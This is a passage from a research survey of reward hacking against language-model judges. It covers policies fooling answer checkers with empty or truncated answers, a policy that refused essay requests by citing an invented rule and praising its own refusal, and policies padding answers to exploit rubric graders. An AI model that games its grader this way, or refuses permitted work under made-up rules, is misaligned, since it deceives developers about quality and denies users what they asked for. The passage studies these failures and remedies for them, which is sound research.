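Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. If so, they should give more false positives on easy questions, which they can solve. Qwen2.5-72B fits this pattern, with an average false positive rate of 87.6% on grade-school arithmetic and 54.0% on olympiad problems. LLaMA3-70B doesn't, with rates of 83.4% and 89.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

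A more direct test is to remove the question from the prompt, so that the judge sees only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average then fell from 87.6% to zero on the arithmetic benchmark and from 78.7% to 2.8% on another mathematics benchmark. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where the judge may also need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues gave the same model a prompt that left out the question and also told it to reject nonsense, and it accepted only 1.2% of their bogus answers on average.

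The relation with size may hold only in this setting. In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger judges were generally harder to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies against judges that saw no reference answer, and the larger judge in each model family was fooled less.

Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. They changed the prompt and the number of attempts together, so the results don't separate the effects of the two changes. Voting should help only when mistakes are occasional. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer 80% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will accept it 94% of the time.

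### Sound instructions, badly applied

The standard prompt in these tests instructed judges to answer no if a solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A bare heading is clearly incomplete, so it should score 0 under those instructions, which matches the value the designers gave it. The judge scored it 1, so the specification error is zero and the grader error is +1.

The instructions have the judge compare only final answers, so a lucky guess gets full marks. This is a small specification error, but it had nothing to do with the collapse.

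Removing the question from the prompt fixed much of the fault by making the same task easier to do correctly. Both prompts require the judge to give the same verdict on an empty answer, so the improvement does not show that the longer prompt was to blame.

A careful reader could have foreseen the problem from the boat's scoring rule, but not from the judge's instructions. Still, submitting a blank answer to the judge before training would have been a simple check.

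### Retraining on truncated answers

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that the policy had exploited.

They then picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one says that to solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median and average of the donations. They labelled all 20,000 as wrong and checked that none matched the ten test phrases. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples.

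An earlier judge, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on only the original 160,000 examples, so comparing the two judges shows roughly what effect the truncated answers had.

| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average false positives | Worst single result | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
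| Trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement in the average came with the ordinary examples, although the two trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one. The truncated answers mattered more for the worst case and did almost no harm to normal judging. Such harm was a real risk, since a judge could avoid false positives by rejecting every answer. The agreement figures come from 500 responses that five of the researchers graded by majority vote.

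Huang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before giving its verdict, more accurate on normal answers but easier to fool with several kinds of bogus ones. When they used the judge to train a policy, the rewards it gave surged after about 450 steps, but scores from GPT-4o, used as the reference, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

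A different judge, trained to give its verdict directly, stayed within 0.004 of the gold score throughout a similar run. Huang and colleagues argue that a judge's intermediate reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. But a direct verdict can't be enough protection, because Qwen2.5-72B also answered with a bare yes or no in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Training a policy against a hardened judge

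Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judge only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it. A policy in training writes many thousands of responses and repeats whatever the judge rewards, while the ten phrases stay the same however the judge changes.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested a much larger set of new phrases on the repaired judge. At least one of them fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with practically none for the original ten. The rate for any single phrase must be lower, and the phrases had no effect when the team added them to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone. The repair therefore generalized well beyond its training examples, but not completely.

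They also trained policies against another judge, Qwen3-30B, before and after retraining it to reject such phrases. With the original judge, five of ten runs collapsed on one mathematics benchmark and three of ten on another. With the retrained judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a judge retrained on bad examples can resist exploitation even when a policy is trained against it, although the judge and examples differed from those in Zhao and colleagues' repair.

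Blocking individual phrases is less promising. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had exploited a different kind in the original runs and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the kind that the policy had first exploited, and it began exploiting another kind 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first.

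An agent in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed a language-model judge. The developers added a general check on output style rather than banning particular strings, and saw no further reward hacking in later runs. *Cooper* (2025) keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains, much as fresh labels did in the Atari experiments, and reports that this also reduced reward hacking.

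Truncated answers teach a judge to reject responses that are missing a solution, but a policy can also learn to write complete solutions that are wrong. Wang trained two small policies on grade-school arithmetic with judges that saw the question and the response but no reference answer. In every combination where he recorded the acceptance rate, the judge accepted more answers after training. The policies' accuracy on new questions never rose by more than four percentage points on average, and it often fell. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

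The accepted answers were fluent and usually set out in full. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with the reference answer could catch this by comparing two numbers, as Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge should, but a judge without one has to check the addition.

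## A judge that reasons, and a policy that learned to persuade it

Essays, unlike arithmetic problems, have no reference answer, so developers who train models on open-ended requests have to rely on a judge's opinion of quality. A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool than one that scores immediately. An experiment from March 2026 tested this using the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large model supplies the gold score in place of people.

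With reasoning judges, the gold score rose throughout training. The researchers then read the responses and found that their best-scoring policy refused users' requests.

### Small judges trained on a large judge's scores

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It scored responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. The team used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

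Some of these judges learned to output only a score, while others learned to write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning on about 164,000 examples, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching the gold judge's score.

The team trained three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's responses to a separate set of requests.

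Some responses in preliminary trials contained attempts to manipulate the judges. The team therefore told the judges to check each response for content designed to win a high score, and to treat any response containing it as very poor.

### One gold score falls and another rises

Most policies trained against judges that answered immediately eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but training ended in severe reward hacking at every judge size. KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent it, which matches what Gao and colleagues found in 2022.

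The policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters again came close to the maximum training reward, but this time the gold score rose too. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This rise does not by itself show that reasoning prevented overoptimization.

Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to more reward hacking than those that wrote about 200, and training against judges that wrote nearly 1,000 produced the highest gold scores. With a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still fell, but less severely than with a judge of the same size that scored without reasoning first.

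### What the policy wrote

The researchers read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and every response used the same strategy. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing such essays, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real and concluded that the response contained nothing adversarial.

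Like the bare heading that fooled an answer checker, this refusal works on almost any request. That may be why the gold score climbed so steeply once the policy found it. The team also attributes the late rise to the policy finding effective strategies after enough exploration.

Under the written instructions, the refusal should have scored close to 0, so both judges made a large grader error. But the small judge was trained on the gold judge's scores, and measured against those scores it made almost no error. It had copied a fault in its labels, as a reward model would if it were trained on the judgments of people who thought the hovering robot hand was grasping the ball. Matching the gold judge more closely would therefore not have fixed the problem.

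The team also changed the format, content and structure of the gold judge's prompt and added rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

### Nearly level with o3

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a widely used benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 harder ones, mostly in subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for style.

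| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy trained against a judge that compares two responses | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy trained against a judge that scores one response | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.5% | 9.2% |

The policy in the second row had 8 billion parameters and scored almost the same as o3. Without the style adjustment, it won 99.2% and 97.2% of comparisons, more than any other model on the list.

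Its training judge, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, picked the better of two responses, and each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. These rewards have the same average whether the group is good or bad, so the team tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. The gold score again rose with a reasoning judge and collapsed with a judge that answered without reasoning first.

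This policy's responses added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's own wishes, which put the competing response at a disadvantage.

### Agreement on a fixed test

The team also measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the policies' gold scores hold up? |
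|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, answers at once, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 4B, reasons, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |

Agreement predicted training results poorly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. Lyu and colleagues found something similar in answer checking, where six of their judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers, but this did not prevent the exploitation described earlier.

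Only one of the two 4-billion-parameter judges had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably picks up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to fool one also fools the other. Reasoning alone can't explain the result, because the judges trained only by reinforcement learning also reasoned. The team calls access to the gold judge's reasoning essential to the reasoning judges' effectiveness, but it used the gold judge to measure that effectiveness.

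Imitation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also easy to fool. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may have similar weaknesses because OpenAI made both, or most language models may have these weaknesses.

### What a gold judge cannot detect

A gold-judge experiment looks for a gap between two scores. Subtracting the value that the designers intended from both shows what the gap measures:

proxy score − gold score = (proxy score − value) − (gold score − value).

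Suppose a response is worth 2 points, the training judge gives it 9 and the gold judge gives it 2. The gap of 7 reveals the training judge's error. If both judges give 9 to a worthless refusal, the gap is 0, the same as for an excellent essay that deserves a 9. Comparing the scores can therefore detect only errors that the two judges don't share. A falling gold score is still a good warning sign, but a rising one is weak evidence of quality until somebody reads the responses.

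Gao and colleagues had warned that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. They also warned about policies that manipulate their graders. The March policy fits that warning, since its responses were tailored to the judge, whether or not the policy had any concept of being graded. The 2022 curves eventually bend downwards, but the March policy's curve turned sharply upwards, which is harder to recognize as a failure.

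The evidence for such a complete deception is still narrow. Only the Llama policy reached these benchmark scores, and the team attributes the two Qwen policies' lower scores to differences between the starting models. A single model also supplied all the gold scores. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning judges usually did worse, but those runs ended well before the step at which the steep rise began in the March experiment.

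The March team did not report ratings from people, either. Someone who had asked for an essay would probably not be satisfied with a refusal, so even a few human ratings might have exposed this strategy. Human ratings would not necessarily expose every strategy, since the people who watched the robot hand were fooled.

### How much a second judge adds

If two judges can share a weakness, a panel of judges is less reassuring than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges made mistakes on the same pairs of responses. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much independent evidence as

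n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. Their main panel of ten consisted of five small open models, each used with two prompts, and had a correlation of 0.206. That makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges.

More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

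Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But the small models were also much less accurate, and on one dataset a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

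Hossain and colleagues used ordinary responses, so these figures don't show how often judges would fail together on responses that a policy had optimized. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one source of shared errors in multiple-choice tests, where a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Checking judges against known answers

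Later experiments in 2026 used mathematics, where a program can supply the gold score by comparing the final answer with a known one.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve grade-school problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on the verdicts. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the same answers to other judges.

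| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

After training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would all have accepted about 497, so most of the overlap reflects how easy each judge was to fool. More worryingly, training against one judge made the answers more convincing to all three.

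When the training reward was unanimous approval by the three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This procedure depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, as Qwen3-4B could 93% of the time. In a coding test, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse with the procedure than without it.

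The remedy is harder to apply to open-ended requests, which have no single answer for the judge to commit to. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 already has instructions to write its own answer before judging, and the March policy still scored 86.2%.

Wang tested whether the small policies in his judge experiments had failed to improve because they couldn't learn the task. When he used the known answers as the reward, with the same training recipe, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points. The judges were therefore the reason it hadn't improved in the earlier experiments. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain with either kind of reward, so its results are less informative.

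In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with larger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth.

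They then added a critic, which was the same policy with a different prompt. The critic argued that the solution was wrong, and its reward was 1 minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic. Kenton and colleagues consider this more useful than the higher peak, because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

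The critic needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time. The judge favoured length, so adding a critic had given the policy a second way to exploit the same judge.

### Right answers that judges reject together

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At its default setting, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter.

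At the strictest setting, this judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model trained against it then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it still named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

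To confirm the cause, they copied the judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting and changed only those on the 12 training answers. The model refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

The judges came from different developers but rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The two models still came to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals when a majority vote of five replaced the single judge.

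Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem, because both looked about the same as under an equally strict grader that placed its rejections at random. Yue and Vance got better results without a judge. They rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. On new questions, the results were on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those from training with the answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they had known.

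## Written criteria marked by a model

A judge that grades an answer as a whole has to work out what makes an answer good, while a judge given a rubric only has to check whether the answer meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed rubrics as a middle way between answer checkers, which need a single right answer, and reward models, which often reward superficial features such as length.

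In one study, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a good reference answer to work from. A policy whose training judge was given these rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. A policy whose judge gave ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric scored 23.9%.

This reward can have both specification error and grader error. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two separately in an experiment published in May 2026.

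### One rubric, marked twice

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|,

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ those with negative weights, and Σ all of them.

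Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle. The answer says to rest the ankle and see a doctor if it can't bear weight, but doesn't explain why.

| Criterion | Weight | Marked correctly | Half-met criterion credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to see a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight, and explains that it may be broken | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends a hot bath on the first day | −2 | 0 | 0 |
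| **Reward** | | (3 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 | (3 + 5 + 2) / 10 = 1 |

Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to give credit for a multi-part criterion only if the answer meets every part, so the extra 0.5 is grader error. An answer that included the explanation would also score 1, so the policy earns no extra reward from this judge for writing it.

Real rubrics are longer. The experiment used medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection generated with language models that averages more than 30 criteria for each medical prompt. To make the rubrics harder to satisfy, a model also added criteria based on what made two of the best answers to each prompt exceptional. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so they discouraged errors through criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements".

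### Credit that three judges refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers using the same rubrics and instructions. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

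Every 25 steps, the team marked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

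| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A policy with a high exploitation rate may still have learned something. With the weak judge in medicine, the reward computed from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then levelled off, while the training reward kept climbing. The exploitation rate counts only new credit, so it can rise partly because genuine improvements are running out. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

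HealthBench scores, marked by GPT-4.1, show the same split. Trained with the weak judge, the medical policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Trained with the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was at 31.6% at step 450. GPT-4.1 is a reasonable marker for this test because it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

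Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall with a newer 8-billion-parameter policy. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On the harder HealthBench questions, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Nearly all of the training judge's errors favoured the policy. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, which is why developers train against the weaker judge.

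As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion counts every time. Leaving out half of them barely changed the peak gold scores but slowed the later decline. Late in training, the average gold score was 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine.

The panel in the May experiment can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with human experts on 200 prompts, using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and about 75 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts as well as the panel did, and the weak one was only four to six points behind. The comparison used answers from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how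 well the panel marks answers from models trained to get high marks from a judge.

### Half-met, implied or only roughly right

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, as with the ankle.
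- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer left unsaid, such as a claim that seemed to follow from the context or the reason behind a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the match was too loose. The answer mentioned a related idea, or was merely on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The sorting method may explain part of this consistency, since one model described every mistake and was told to leave out the medical or scientific content. Still, the result suggests that the policies were exploiting ordinary marking errors rather than discovering new tricks. These errors are harder to fix than an answer checker's acceptance of a bare heading, which developers can address by adding blank answers to the training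 data, because a half-met criterion looks different on every prompt.

How soon a policy starts exploiting a rubric judge depends on the judge's bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a rubric judge and found that policies began exploiting them between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally began sooner when the favoured feature was already common in good answers.

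### A warning signal without outside judges

Having three leading models mark every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They compute it in four steps:

1. Show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric in view.
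3. Calculate it again for the same answers with only the user's question in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy writes as it would if it could see the rubric.

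In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward did not help locate this peak, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest, though. In tests with medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the best gap lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

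The method depends on the policy answering well when it can see the rubric. Even before training, the medical policy earned a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown them, so a large part of its task was to learn which points a rubric was likely to reward.

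However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because the rubric is its standard of comparison. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubrics hardly measured.

### Better marks, worse answers

The three panel models also compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. In the medical run with the strong judge, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The panel and the answers were the same in both comparisons, so errors by the training judge can't explain the reversal.

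Without the rubric, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 as follows.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers covered more material but were worse in every other respect, and they grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the stronger judge. GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

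The panel judged without the rubric, but its prompt still had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The wording of such instructions can change results a great deal. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to compare several trained policies with their original model. One policy won 20.7% of comparisons under this prompt and 88.6% under another prompt that also had no rubric. They didn't report results for ordinary rubric training under the second prompt.

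*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better support for the reversal. It trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, three times on medical rubrics. The policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

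The evidence is less consistent outside medicine. When two judges in the same experiment compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained policy in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed about science. The size of the effect varies even in medicine. On HealthBench questions, Mahmoud and colleagues' trained policy received an overall rating of 4.41, only slightly below the original model's 4.64.

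### What the rubrics leave out

To find out why the rubrics favoured worse answers, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the rewarding criteria to meeting 42.5%, but its share of penalizing criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

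The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way an answer might be false, padded or irrelevant.

Suppose the answer about the ankle also claims that every sprain heals within three days and adds a page about injured footballers. No criterion covers either addition, so a perfect judge would still give it 0.5. The designers have to change the reward to remove the fault.

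This experiment showed only a correlation between the missing penalties and the worse answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to include more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. They also trained only one policy in each setting. Experiments that changed the reward and retrained the policy are better evidence of the cause.

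### Repairing the reward

Ryu and colleagues made such changes with the same starting model and medical rubrics. After ordinary rubric training, the policy won 3.1% of comparisons with the original model. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, raised this to 4.3%. Giving more weight to the existing criteria about what to avoid raised it to 8.5%.

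The two extra criteria did so little partly because, added to 30 others of equal weight, they carry only about 6% of the total. Each is also marked yes or no, so removing 49 of an answer's 50 unnecessary sentences doesn't raise its score.

What worked was to check each sentence. Ryu and colleagues call the share of rubric weight that an answer earns its recall, and the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct its precision. In the simplest version, the reward is their harmonic mean:

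R = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The new reward gives 0.32 to an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2, and 0.6 to one with 0.6 for both. The policy trained on this reward won 68.0% of comparisons. Its answers averaged about 3,500 characters, compared with 9,200 after ordinary rubric training, while its recall was only slightly lower, at 32.5% rather than 35.7%. The comparison prompt specifies much the same qualities as the new reward, which may inflate the win rate, but the answers did change a lot.

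*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the weighted sum, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters. The researchers tested this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers then sorted the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into a few groups, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of what training had lost. Making the answers 42% shorter while keeping the ordinary sum raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone was not the main problem.

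The researchers conclude that the medical criteria did not cause the loss, but their results don't establish this. Two-thirds of the loss remained after the regrouping, and missing criteria could explain much of it. Their full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. This method reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The two explanations are compatible, and in both the fault lies in the specification, because designers choose both the criteria and how to add them up. In Ryu and colleagues' experiments and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the answers improved when researchers changed the reward but kept the same training judge.

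## What the cases share and where they differ

The experiments so far are hard to compare because each used a different policy, task and gold score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), by Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues, removes most of these differences. It trained the same model on the same task against an exact reward and seven kinds of flawed grader, and computed the true reward of every response.

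### One task, eight graders

The model explains the decisions of a system that allows or blocks requests from AI agents, such as a request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains credentials, and an ordered list of rules decides the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all to find which features settle a decision. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped.

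The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. Late in one run, the model cited eight features, only three of which belonged to a minimal reason. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55, but the grader used in that run gave it 1.

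The 4-billion-parameter model started at 0.73 and averaged 0.87 after 150 steps with the exact reward. The last column below is the shortfall from 0.87, averaged over one or two runs.

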